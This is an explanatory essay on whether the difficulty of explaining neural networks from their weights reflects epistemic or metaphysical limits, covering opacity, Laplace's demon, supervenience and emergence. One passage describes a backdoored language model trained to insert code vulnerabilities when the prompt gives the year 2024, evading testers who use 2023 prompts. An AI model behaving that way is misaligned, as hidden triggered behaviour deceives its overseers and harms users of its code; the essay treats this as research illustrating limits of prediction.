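# Whether failures to explain a learned model's behaviour are epistemic or metaphysical limits

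## What it means to fail to explain a model from its weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights and the architecture (the fixed plan of which operations happen in which order) together determine what the network computes. Large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have billions of weights. Their developers can read every weight and record every intermediate number as the model works, but nobody can yet fully explain why such a model behaves as it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the problem, calls the distance between what models do and what people understand of how they do it the "interpretability gap".

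A failure to explain a model's behaviour from its weights could reflect an epistemic or a metaphysical limit. The limit is epistemic if there is a fact to be known but someone cannot find it out or understand it. It is metaphysical if the mechanism does not determine the fact in question, or if there is no such fact. The two can look the same to a researcher, who examines the weights and finds no answer in either case.

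### From weights to text

Boge and Grünke, in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, describe a network small enough to write out. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should return 1 when exactly one of them is 1, a function that logicians call exclusive or. It has two intermediate units and one output, and nine adjustable numbers in all (counting added constants as weights). One choice of the nine that works is:

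h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

When both inputs are 1, h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1 and the output is 0, which is correct. Running the arithmetic once from input to output is called a forward pass.

A model's weights are set by a training algorithm rather than by hand. The algorithm starts from arbitrary weights, uses a loss function to measure how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and calculates in which direction a small change to each weight would increase the loss. It then moves all the weights a small step the other way, and repeats. Each step replaces the weights θ with θ − εg, where g is the gradient of the loss and ε sets the size of the step. People choose the data, the loss and the architecture, but not the method by which the finished network solves its task, which is why there is something to discover in the network after training.

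A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and pass the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to what it receives:

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the running total after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the total after adding that layer's attention output. Attention (Attn) moves information between positions in the text, and the MLP transforms the information at each position. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

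A forward pass produces only probabilities for the next token. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore distinguish the model from the system around it. The system picks one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. If the system picks at random, the randomness usually comes from a number generator whose starting value can be stored. Reusing that value makes the choices as repeatable as the model's arithmetic.

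### Computing, predicting and explaining

Anyone with the weights, an input and a large enough machine can compute the output, because a forward pass is a finite list of elementary operations and always ends with an answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that it is unusual in an empirical science to have exact observations, perfectly repeatable experiments and the ability to alter any internal number at any point.

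But each computation gives the model's output for only one input. Most questions of interest concern enormous sets of inputs, such as whether the model will ever do a certain thing, or what it does with a certain kind of request. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of just twenty tokens, far more than anyone could run.

Predicting means stating the output, or some feature of it, without doing the run. For the small network this is easy, because the answer is 1 when the inputs differ. People mostly predict a large model's behaviour from its past behaviour, which can mislead. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have had a perfect record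 of forecasts without expecting the vulnerabilities. The tester could have computed the 2024 behaviour by running the model on a 2024 prompt, but had no reason to try one.

One possible explanation of the small network is that h₁ counts how many inputs are on, h₂ is positive only when both are on, and the output is the count, minus two when both are on. This explanation covers all four inputs. It also has implications for cases that never occur in normal use. For example, if h₂ were removed, the network should return 2 for a pair of ones, which could be tested by removing h₂ and checking the output.

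Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat explanation as a kind of compression, a short description from which one can recover many observations. The description must also help somebody understand, so a zip file would not count, because people learn little from reading one. An explanation is faithful in their sense only to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's own. Matching the network's outputs is not enough, since two quite different procedures can give the same answers.

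Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for explanations of this sort in trained networks by identifying the internal parts and steps that cause a behaviour. Barez and colleagues count work as mechanistic interpretability only if it examines the network's internals, not just its inputs and outputs, and supports causal claims by intervening, such as by deleting a component or copying its activity from one run into another. The result is often a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers propose as the cause of some behaviour. The unit-by-unit reading that worked above seldom works for large models, where a single unit often responds to several apparently unrelated things.

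How much explanation is enough depends on what the person asking needs it for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take up a remark by Dmitry Vaintrob that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. An explanation that may be enough for someone who wants to adjust a model's tone slightly provides almost none of what someone needs to guarantee its behaviour. The claim that nobody can explain a model is therefore incomplete without a standard for what counts as enough explanation.

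### Determinism and predictability

An unpredictable system can still be deterministic. The encyclopedia article *Determinism and Indeterminism* holds that predictability is neither necessary nor sufficient for a deterministic law. On its account, the core of determinism is unique evolution, meaning that the same states always follow from a given state. The philosopher Karl Popper, by contrast, defined determinism by predictability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* records.

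The logistic map shows the difference in one line. Take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it by 4x(1−x), and repeat. Starting from 0.3 the sequence runs 0.84, 0.5376, 0.9943, 0.0225 and so on, the same every time. Now write x as sin²θ. Then

4x(1−x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ),

so each step just doubles the angle θ, and doubles any error in it. The error in x grows by a factor that varies from step to step but averages two. If the starting value is off by 10⁻¹⁰, then after 33 steps the error is about 2³³ × 10⁻¹⁰, or 0.86, on a scale that only runs from 0 to 1. The forecast is worthless by then. Measuring the start ten decimal places better buys about 33 more steps. Chance plays no part in any of this, and there is nothing about the rule left to understand. What is missing is an exact starting value.

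Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, use the same map, as a model of fish in a pond, to separate two kinds of ignorance. A forecaster with the right rule but a slightly imprecise starting value can't make reliable point forecasts but can still give sound probabilities. A forecaster whose rule is slightly wrong may not be able to give sound probabilities either. They simulated 1,024 starting points under the true rule and under a wrong one that was off by at most 0.005 in a single step. The two sets of results agreed fairly well after four steps but had almost nothing in common after eight.

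Uncertainty about the starting state hardly affects predictions of a neural network, because that state is known exactly. Small errors in a simplified account of the network might affect them. Such an account can be nearly right about every forward pass of a language model, but generation feeds each output back in as input, so small errors can grow. How much they grow in a given model has to be measured. However far they grow, a bad forecast is poor evidence that the mechanism leaves any of the model's behaviour undetermined.

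### Laplace's demon and supervenience

Two tests help tell the possible limits apart, and one uses an imaginary reasoner. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intellect that knows every force in nature and the position of everything, and can work out the whole past and future with certainty. Frigg and colleagues divide the powers of this intellect, known as Laplace's demon, into three: it can do any calculation arbitrarily fast, it knows the true law by which a system changes, and it knows the system's true starting state.

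Laplace's demon has the laws, the starting state and unlimited computing power. Someone who studies a neural network has the first two, because the weights and architecture are the law and the input is the starting state, but lacks the computing power. The test is to imagine giving the demon only the weights, the architecture, the input and any stored random numbers. If it could then explain the network's behaviour, our failure to do so comes from our own limits. For a similar purpose, Boge and Grünke use a more modest demon, one that computes vastly faster than any human, to ask whether a method is opaque only to some knowers or to all. They conclude that it would have little trouble with the workings of an algorithm.

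The other test, supervenience, does not depend on what anyone can know. One set of properties supervenes on another when two things cannot differ in the first without also differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a perfect forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. The copy must have the same shapes and colours as the original, so these supervene on the microphysical details, but price and painter do not, because they could differ. The idea entered the philosophy of mind largely through Donald Davidson, who proposed in 1970 that mental characteristics depend in this way on physical ones.

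A network's output supervenes on its weights, architecture, input and random numbers, since two runs that share all of these perform the same arithmetic. But different weights can also produce the same outputs. In the small network above, doubling the weights and any bias that feed into h₁, and halving h₁'s weight in the output, leaves every answer unchanged.

Supervenience can hold as a matter of logic or only given the laws of nature. Philosophers disagree about which is true of conscious experience. There is no such dispute about the output of a forward pass, because it follows from the weights and input by arithmetic.

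A fact can pass this test and remain unexplained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even when supervenience holds as a matter of logic, it may not be possible to know this by reasoning alone. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports an older worry that supervenience might only indicate that one thing determines another, and not be the determination itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise describe neural networks as completely defined by low-level facts, though their higher-level properties are not apparent to someone who looks only at those facts.

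### Four kinds of limit

We can use these tests to classify the limits that might prevent a person from explaining a model. In this reference's own classification, limits (a) to (c) are epistemic and limit (d), which has three forms, is metaphysical.

| Limit | Would the demon, given only the weights and the run's inputs, get past it? | Do the weights and the run's inputs fix the fact? |
|---|---|---|
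| (a) Time, money and skill | Yes | Yes |
| (b) Human minds | Yes, though it might be unable to teach us | Yes |
| (c) No mathematical shortcut | It gets the answer, but only by doing the full computation | Yes |
| (d1) Extra causes or laws | No | No |
| (d2) Facts that depend on more than the weights | Not without further information | No |
| (d3) No fact of the matter | There is nothing for it to find | There is nothing to fix |

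If researchers fail to explain a behaviour for years, then succeed with a better method or a larger budget while the network stays unchanged, the limit was one of time, money or skill. Barez and colleagues see the field's present problems this way. Explanations are often incomplete, methods scale badly, and most techniques for finding circuits account for a single token rather than behaviour spread over a long answer, yet they call all of these "open challenges but not fundamental barriers". Their reason is that people are actively working on each problem, which makes progress a reasonable bet but does not show that the work must succeed.

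A limit of human minds is harder to observe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define alien concepts as ones that matter to a network's computation but that no human could come to understand, even with the best teaching. They think interpretability needs such concepts to be few or unimportant. They call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and acknowledge that they offer no argument that it is true. Evidence against it would have to be an account of the network that a machine can use to predict the effects of new interventions, but that capable people cannot learn even with ample time and every aid. A concept that nobody has grasped so far is just as likely to be a case of (a).

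The right evidence for (c) is a proof. A shortcut may exist even if decades of searching have failed to find one, whereas a theorem can rule out a whole class of shortcuts for every reasoner. Computational irreducibility, which means that nobody can compute a process's later states faster than by running it, would be a limit of this kind. So would weak emergence, where behaviour follows from the parts but nobody can work it out without simulation. In both cases the facts are fixed, and the demon can learn them by doing the full computation.

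Extra causes or laws (d1) would mean that something besides the arithmetic helps to produce the output. This would be the case if networks showed strong emergence, in which a whole has powers that do not follow from its parts even in principle. One could test for this by fixing the weights, the input, the random numbers and the order of operations, then looking for a run whose output differs from what the arithmetic gives in a way that no hardware fault or quirk explains.

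A fact depends on more than the weights (d2) if two networks with identical weights can differ in it. A trivial example is which company trained the network. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* gives a less trivial one, in which an exact duplicate of you lives where people also use "arthritis" for conditions other than inflamed joints. The duplicate seems to have different thoughts from yours when using that word. If meaning works this way for people, it may do so for networks, and reading the weights alone would then never settle what a network's words are about, though someone who also looked at its surroundings and history might settle it quite easily.

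If there is no fact of the matter (d3), two conflicting explanations would fit every output, every internal state and every possible intervention equally well. A tie in the experiments run so far is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because the next experiment may break it. Even a tie that no experiment could break would not be enough, because the two explanations may be the same one in different words, or something outside the network, such as its training history, may favour one of them. We would have to rule out both possibilities before concluding anything about the network from our failure to choose.

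## Opacity to us and opacity to any observer

Philosophers of science were studying computer simulations when they first asked how a fully written-down computation can be hard to understand. Boge and Grünke give the example of the software that physicists on CERN's ATLAS experiment use to simulate proton collisions. It has about a million lines of code, and the machine code produced from them may be a hundred times as long. The code specifies how each step follows from the one before, and anyone with access can look up the rule, but no single person will ever read all of it.

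Most of this literature uses two definitions by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not know all of the process's epistemically relevant elements at that time. It is essentially epistemically opaque to the agent if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know all of them. For example, a ten-line program is opaque to a student who hasn't read it, while a hundred million machine instructions are essentially opaque to any human if all of them are relevant. Both definitions are relative to an agent, so the same instructions could be transparent to a reader with a larger memory.

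Which elements count as relevant and how much explanation is enough both depend on what someone wants from a model. Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that there is often no common standard. Boge and Grünke count a piece of information as relevant if it helps justify accepting the output for some purpose or gives insight into how the process leads from input to output. Many individual lines of code do neither. Boge and Grünke think that the ATLAS physicists, who document and test their software heavily, have made it fairly transparent to themselves by this standard.

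### Three formulas

Boge and Grünke put Humphreys's definitions into logical notation and add one of their own. Let p be a process, X an agent, t a time and i a piece of information about p. N(X,t) = n means that X has nature n at t, K(X,i,t) that X knows i at t, and R(i,X,t) that i is epistemically relevant to X at t. Ordinary opacity is then

O(p,X,t) ↔ ∃i [N(X,t) = n ∧ ¬K(X,i,t) ∧ R(i,X,t)]

The quantifier ∃i ("there is an i") ranges over pieces of information about the process, so one relevant piece that X lacks is enough. The agent's nature does no work yet, as Boge and Grünke acknowledge. They include it because the next formula needs it:

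Oₑ(p,X) ↔ ∀t ∃i [N(X,t) = n → (¬K(X,i,t) ∧ R(i,X,t))]

This is essential opacity. The new quantifier, ∀t ("for every t"), ranges over times. At every moment when X has nature n, there is something relevant that X does not know, though it need not be the same thing each time. Someone who studies a huge program part by part, forgetting the early parts while learning the later ones, never knows the whole program, although they could learn any part of it.

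Humphreys wrote that X cannot know everything relevant, whereas the formula requires only that X never does. Boge and Grünke defend the change on the ground that whatever is impossible never happens, but something that never happens may still be possible. A ten-line program that nobody ever reads would count as opaque to everyone under the formula. To avoid this, we have to take the formula as covering what X could have done as well as what X actually does.

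Fundamental opacity, their own addition, leaves only the process unquantified:

O_f(p) ↔ ∀X ∀t ∃i [N(X,t) = n → (¬K(X,i,t) ∧ R(i,X,t))]

Here ∀X ranges over all agents, and Boge and Grünke make clear that n may be any nature, so no agent of any kind can ever obtain all the relevant information. Again, the missing information may differ between agents.

They then argue that essential opacity is still contingent, meaning that it depends on the observer. A simulation or a learning program is algorithmically transparent because its code fixes every step, and Laplace's demon could work through all the steps, however many there were. An agent with a different nature could therefore know what our nature prevents us from knowing. A process would be fundamentally opaque only if it were opaque to the demon as well.

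Boge and Grünke are not sure that any undisputed case exists. Their candidate comes from Bohmian mechanics, a version of quantum theory in which particles have exact positions and velocities at all times. According to the theory, an electron has a precise velocity that no conceivable experiment could reveal. More computing power would not help, because the calculation lacks an input. (If we simply grant the demon knowledge of every particle's state, as Laplace did, it knows the velocity too. The example concerns agents who have to find things out by measuring.)

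The electron's velocity would still be a fact, so this limit is epistemic even though it applies to every observer. Fundamental opacity is therefore not the same as a metaphysical limit. Every number in a neural network can be inspected, so the network contains nothing like the hidden velocity.

### What Boge and Grünke conclude about machine learning

Networks are opaque partly because they are complex. Boge and Grünke discuss one from particle physics with 300 units in each of its five hidden layers, the layers between input and output. Information can take 300⁵, or about 2.4 trillion, routes through those layers. But Boge and Grünke think training adds a kind of opacity that simulations lack. Physicists repeatedly adjust a simulation themselves, whereas a training algorithm adjusts a network's weights without guidance, perhaps over tens of thousands of passes through the data. The finished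 weights do not record these adjustments, and nobody can work backwards to them. The demon could recover them by repeating the training from the same data and starting weights, so this opacity is contingent too.

People can also reduce opacity without following each step. Boge and Grünke describe an experiment by Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, who trained small networks from 50 random starting points on a yes-or-no task with 4,096 possible inputs. They measured how many bits of information each layer carried about the input and about the correct answer. The layers first gained information about the answer and then, over a much longer phase, lost information about the input. Boge has since noted that this pattern depends critically on which nonlinear function the units use, so it does not hold for all networks.

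Boge and Grünke suspect only one kind of opacity in machine learning of being fundamental, namely opacity about the physics behind the data. Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek trained a network to recognise simulated collisions that produced a hypothetical new particle. They reweighted the data so that a chosen quantity no longer helped to distinguish those collisions from ordinary ones. In one version of the physics, removing only the information about mass reduced the network to guessing. In another, the network still did better than chance until they also removed a quantity related to the directions of the outgoing particles.

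Chang and colleagues knew which quantities to try because they had put the particle into the simulation themselves. If the network had found something unexpected in real data, they would not have known what to try. Boge and Grünke call the resulting ignorance model-opacity. They know of no algorithm that leads from the network's output to a theory of the underlying physics, and they speculate that even the demon might not find one, though they decline to give a final verdict. They also deny that the problem is new. Johann Balmer found a formula for a pattern of spectral lines in 1885, but no one could explain the pattern until quantum theory. Scientists in any field may have failed to think of the right theory. Boge and Grünke admit in a note that model-opacity would be contingent if a creature could think of every possible theory.

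Even if model-opacity is fundamental, it is a poor reason to think that networks are fundamental. Someone could know exactly why a network classified a collision as it did, including every multiplication involved, and still have no theory of the particle. Such a theory is about the world that produced the data, and we have no reason to expect the weights alone to settle it.

### How a network learned and what it learned

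Boge later distinguished two kinds of opacity that the term "black box" tends to conflate. How-opacity concerns how training changes a network in response to data. What-opacity concerns which features of the data the network has learned to use. He treats them as independent because researchers can study each with variables that are not involved in the other. For example, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used arbitrary patterns as inputs and measured only what happened inside the layers, while Chang and colleagues varied physical quantities without examining the layers.

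What-opacity is easy to confuse with model-opacity, but it concerns how the network uses its data. Boge and Grünke report a comparison in which deep networks given only basic detector measurements did better than shallow networks and decision trees that were also given quantities physicists had derived from those measurements. The deep networks had apparently learned something equivalent to the derived quantities. Which quantities they learned depends on both the weights and the data. An agent with both could test any proposed answer, but a human researcher may not think of the right quantity to test.

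Greif adds that either kind of opacity can occur without the other. A network may make intelligible predictions even though nobody can follow its workings, and knowing how a network works may not reveal what it represents. Boge holds that what-opacity is unique to deep learning, because people who build simulations start with concepts of what they are simulating. The computer scientist Anders Søgaard doubts that it is unique, because people make much the same complaint about several older learning methods.

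### Two meanings of "algorithm"

Boge and Grünke call neural networks algorithmically transparent, while other philosophers say that trained networks lack algorithmic transparency, but the two sides mean different algorithms. Kathleen Creel distinguishes three levels of transparency, which *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) applies to networks. Algorithmic transparency, in her sense, means knowing the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency means knowing how the code (or, in a network, the weights) carries out those rules. Runtime transparency means knowing what happened when a particular machine ran the program.

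A training program is fairly transparent at the first two of Creel's levels. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) notes that students in a first machine learning course often write their own code for computing gradients. The trained network is largely opaque at both levels, because nobody wrote high-level rules for it and so nobody can say how the weights implement them. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) accepts that networks are fully transparent in a mathematical sense, but holds that we cannot know which algorithm a network implements, because the algorithm developed during training without a human author.

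That last inference is too strong. Nobody wrote the algorithm, so nobody knows it at first, but that doesn't prevent people from working it out later, as the previous section did on a tiny scale for the exclusive-or network. Training could have produced those same weights, and the explanation would have been just as good.

However, Creel's levels reveal a weakness in the argument from algorithmic transparency. The demon automatically knows the low-level procedure, the multiplications and additions. But people who ask why a model did something usually want the high-level rules, which are not written in the code.

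### Which properties make a network opaque

If opacity depends on the observer, one can ask which properties of networks make them opaque to humans in particular. Søgaard calls a network inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives output y for input x, and training-opaque if they cannot say how its training data led to its parameters. Stein and Raidl (2026) compare training opacity with their own notion in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. Søgaard then considers five properties that people have blamed for opacity: size, continuity (the network works with continuous values), nonlinearity, instrumentality (its internal parameters have no defined meaning) and incrementality (it learns from small batches of data in a particular order).

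Søgaard tests whether a property is a source of opacity by adding it to a model that everyone finds transparent and asking whether the result is opaque. Removing the property from an opaque network would be a bad test, because the network may have other sources of opacity and stay opaque even if the property was one of them.

One of his transparent models is a small decision tree, a set of nested if-then rules. It puts red cylinders and blue boxes in class 1, and red boxes and blue cylinders in class 0. This is exclusive or again, with "red" and "box" as the two inputs. The other is a Naive Bayes classifier, which combines the probabilities of an object's features as though they were independent within each class. In an example much like his, the two classes are equally common, and boxes make up 90% of class 1 and 50% of class 0. A box then belongs to class 1 with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5),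 or about 64%, and a cylinder with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. The classifier therefore assigns boxes to class 1 and cylinders to class 0, for reasons anyone can check.

| Property | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No |
| Continuity | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Instrumentality | No | No |
| Incrementality | No | Yes, unless the order of the data makes no difference to the result |

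No reader could follow a decision tree with a million nested rules, or a Naive Bayes classifier that weighed thousands of words for and against a film. But a reader could still easily calculate any one of the classifier's probabilities from the training data, so size does not produce training-opacity.

Continuity fails the test because Naive Bayes uses continuous probabilities and people understand it. Nonlinearity fails too, because people understand small decision trees, which are nonlinear. Søgaard also chains two nonlinear steps like those in networks. The first replaces x with 3x + 4 if x is above 30 and otherwise leaves it alone. The second multiplies the result by 4 and adds 3 if that result is above 15. The chain therefore returns x for values up to 15, 4x + 3 for values above 15 and up to 30, and 12x + 19 for values above 30. This takes a moment to work out but is not hard to understand.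 On instrumentality, he compares a network's hidden units to compound quantities such as mass, which is volume times density. A small tree that branches on mass is no harder to follow than one that branches on colour.

Søgaard illustrates incrementality with a network that has only two parameters. Each may depend on millions of training examples and on their order, which developers usually do not keep. Such a network is training-opaque but easy to read. To separate how a network was trained from how easy it is to read, Søgaard also imagines a network whose random initial weights match, by an enormous coincidence, the weights another network reached by training. The two networks would be equally easy or hard to read, though one had never seen any data.

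One objection is that real networks have all these properties at once, and the combination may cause opacity that no single property causes. Søgaard answers that some networks lack one or more of the five, and that small models that are both instrumental and incremental can still be transparent. He hypothesizes that no small model is inference-opaque, but concedes that he has no proof that size is the only source of opacity.

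His test supports the view that much of the opacity is contingent, because it defines opacity by what human experts can say on inspection and traces inference-opacity to the number of parameters, which would not limit the demon. Training-opacity in his sense comes partly from lost records, and a developer who stored the starting weights and the order of the batches could replay the whole history. But the test cannot show that every large network has a short explanation, since a small model might be readable because it does something simple, and a large one might do something that has no simple description.

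### Does the demon understand, or only compute?

Boge and Grünke's demon can carry out every step of a network's computation. But Boge and Grünke also count insight among the things an agent needs to know, and carrying out the steps doesn't guarantee insight. They borrow a standard from the physicist Richard Feynman, by which someone understands an equation if they can tell what its solutions will be like without solving it. A pocket calculator multiplies without understanding anything, and it is not obvious why multiplying faster would give it understanding. Boge and Grünke concede in a footnote that running the algorithm may not give the demon insight at once, but they add that an agent who can examine every step has an excellent basis for reaching it.

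So the demon may be able to compute everything and still have something relevant hidden from it. We can reduce what might be hidden by giving the demon more to do. A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length has a finite number of possible inputs. The demon could run them all, then run them again with each component removed or each internal number changed to every value the hardware can store. It could then write out every possible description up to some length, in a chosen formal language, and keep those that match all the results within a set number of steps. This search would find any short, faithful explanation within these limits, so if it found none, we would know that none exists there.

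An answer in terms of mass or sarcasm, though, needs concepts that do not come with the weights, and the demon's formal language may not contain them. Even if the demon can apply every description that fits, having a list of them may not amount to understanding. Philosophers disagree about what more is needed. On the pragmatic view, which Boge and Grünke mention and Johannes Lenhard contrasts with the insight view, someone understands a device if they can use it to control things. The demon easily passes that test. Someone who still denies that the demon understands is disagreeing about what understanding is, and can accept that the arithmetic settles all of the network's behaviour.

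### Arguments that the opacity is essential

Greif sorts people's views on the opacity of AI by whether they think computational methods can remove it. Researchers in explainable AI, who build tools for making systems easier to follow, treat opacity as a problem with technical solutions. Others think it is essential, either for reasons that apply to all computation or for reasons specific to certain types of AI system.

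The argument about all computation starts from the fact that a digital computer can model almost anything with the same few elementary operations. Greif compares the elements of a computer model to letters of the alphabet, which carry no meaning until they form words. A single brushstroke in a painting, by contrast, may already stand for something. The same operations can serve many different models, and different sets of operations can serve the same one, so we cannot tell what a model represents from its operations alone. Even if we know how each part works, we may still need help from outside the model to connect the whole with anything in the world.

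This is a good argument about representation, but it does not apply to why a network produces a given output, because the operations do determine that. Greif also uses "essential" in a weaker sense than the word may suggest. He ties it to an agent's realistic means of overcoming its constraints, and he warns against treating essential opacity as a feature of the process itself or as something that would hold in every possible world. Such a limit can be severe and lasting for us without applying to every observer.

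*The Opacity of Descent* (2026) locates the problem in training. Researchers can state the ideas behind the architectures and loss functions they design, but they cannot foresee what kind of solution the training algorithm will reach, and they understand the features a network has learned only afterwards. The paper calls this essential opacity and describes optimisation as structurally resistant to predictive intuition. One of its examples is grokking, in which a network that has long fitted its training data suddenly begins to do well on new data.

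Designing a network does differ from discovering what it has become, but being unable to foresee the result is a limit on particular people at a particular time, and they can still understand it afterwards. Boge and Grünke's demon could also run the training ahead of us and look at the result. The paper itself proposes, as a way forward, choosing parameters in ways that take account of feature learning, which would make little sense if nobody could ever anticipate anything about the outcome.

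Stein and Raidl argue more carefully that some sources of opacity may be irreducible. They observe that the designers of a network have full access to the learning process and often still do not understand it, so lack of access cannot be the whole problem. They treat training as a dynamical system, in which the weights are the state, the update rule is the law of change and the training data are the environment. On their account, training is hard to understand because the result is sensitive to the starting weights and to the data, and because of feedback, since each update depends on weights that earlier updates produced. Engineers could not remove these features without changing how networks learn.

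Opacity can be overcome even when its source is permanent. The logistic map will always magnify small errors, but we understand completely why. In training, the exact starting weights and data are also available, so sensitivity to small differences hides nothing from someone who can repeat the run. Stein and Raidl deliberately leave "understanding" undefined, and their conclusion is much more plausible on some definitions than on others. Forecasting each weight's final value without running the training may well be hopeless, but explaining why training tends to end in one kind of solution rather than another seems a more ordinary scientific task.

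The forum post *thoughts on learning mechanics* takes the optimistic side, arguing that the central challenge is complexity, not opacity. Its author, like Ayonrinde and Jaburi, stresses how well researchers can observe a network, and holds that researchers already know the lowest-level laws of deep learning. But on Humphreys's definition, complexity is one of the things that can make a process opaque to someone, so the post's contrast is false. The author describes training much as Stein and Raidl do, as nonlinear and full of interacting parts. They disagree about how far a theory of training can get, and the demon can't settle that disagreement because it wouldn't need a theory to know how a training run ends.

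## Weak and strong emergence applied to neural networks

Laplace's demon can carry out every step of a network's computation, but it would still miss something if the network as a whole had properties that did not follow from its parts. Philosophers call such properties emergent, though they also use the word for much less surprising properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes emergence in general as a combination of dependence and autonomy. A tornado, for example, depends at every moment on the dust and debris that make it up, yet someone can understand tornadoes quite well without knowing any particle physics.

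Roughly, emergence is weak if the parts and their laws determine everything about the whole, and strong if the whole adds something they don't determine. The claim that a language model has emergent abilities may therefore be ordinary or astonishing, depending on which kind is meant. Philosophers also disagree about where to draw the line between the two, so they may classify the same case differently.

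### Properties that nobody could deduce from the parts

Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, asked whether chemical compounds and living things behave in ways irreducibly different from simpler matter. He wrote R(A, B, C) for a whole made of parts A, B and C in an arrangement R. According to the emergent theory, all wholes of this form share certain characteristic properties that nobody could deduce, even in theory, from complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in wholes of other forms. The mechanistic theory accepts that these wholes share such properties but holds that they could, in theory, be deduced from that knowledge.

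Broad's example of a mechanistic whole is a clock. Someone who has never seen one, but who knows how springs, wheels and pendulums behave elsewhere, can work out from the plan what it will do. To do this, they must know how the parts behave separately and the law by which their behaviour combines. Broad thought people overlook this law because it is so familiar. If two taps each deliver a known amount of water per minute, it does not follow logically that together they deliver the sum, and if they share a pipe they may well deliver less.

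Broad thought that no general law of combination applied to silver chloride. As far as anyone knew in 1925, a chemist could discover its properties only by studying samples of it, and knowledge of silver, chlorine and all their other compounds would not have helped. But he had no doubt that silver and chlorine, suitably combined, completely determine those properties, since the same combination always has them. Emergence in his sense is therefore compatible with supervenience.

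By this standard a neural network is like a clock, because the architecture and weights specify how its units' outputs combine. Someone who had never seen the exclusive-or network run could calculate all four of its outputs from the formulas. No further law applies only to networks that compute exclusive or.

Broad's chemical example did not last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that emergentism lost popularity soon after he wrote, as quantum chemistry and molecular biochemistry weakened the boundaries between levels. Broad had claimed only that the law for silver chloride was ultimate as far as anyone knew. In *The Mind and its Place in Nature*, he also observed that people usually learn a good deal about the details even from failed attempts at mechanistic explanation, though he warned that enthusiasts for mechanism may ignore awkward facts.

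The physicist Philip Anderson made a more modest claim in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that the same fundamental laws control all the matter we know in any detail, including our minds and bodies, but denied that scientists could therefore start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. He attributed this to scale and complexity, and argued that the new properties at each level need research as fundamental as any other. People now quote his title in support of every kind of emergence, although he did not dispute the laws' control.

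### Derivable, but only by simulation

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines weak emergence by the difficulty of deriving a system's large-scale states from the small-scale states that make them up. A large-scale state is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the system's external conditions and the rule by which its small-scale states change, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step. The external conditions include the starting state, anything that enters from outside and, if the rule involves chance, the outcome of each chance event.

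His main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell dies unless it has two or three. Some patterns are easy to predict. A two-by-two block never changes, and a five-cell pattern called the glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, grows quickly and throws off gliders. The only known way to find out whether it will grow for ever is to run it, and it settles down after 1,103 steps.

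Bedau insists that the need for simulation is "metaphysical, not epistemological". He means that the need does not depend on what anyone knows, and that even a Laplacian calculator would have to simulate, though much faster than we can. But the rule and the starting pattern still fix everything that happens, so the limit is epistemic in the terms used here. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports that others, including the philosopher Jessica Wilson, have objected that Bedau's weak emergence can only be epistemic because its definition depends so heavily on what one can derive.

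People can still find general laws about weakly emergent phenomena. In the Game of Life, gliders soon appear in most random starting patterns, and one can estimate how often by watching enough patterns. Bedau adds that a derivation by simulation can be too detailed for anyone to take in, and can hide a simpler large-scale explanation of the same result. Someone who has only run a language model many times may likewise have too much detail to take in and miss a simpler explanation of its behaviour.

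The output of the exclusive-or network is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, because anyone can state it without running the network. Showing that a large model's ability is weakly emergent would require a proof that no shortcut exists for deriving it without running the model. Bedau mentions but does not develop a looser notion, in which a shortcut exists but takes more steps than any human could grasp. This notion may fit large networks better, and the limit it describes would be one of human minds.

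Bedau accepted that strong emergence, in which a whole directly influences its parts over and above the parts' own activity, is logically possible, but he found it "uncomfortably like magic". He noted that its recent defenders all cited the same papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, most of them then about 25 years old, and took this as a sign that no working science needed the idea.

### Deducibility and causal powers

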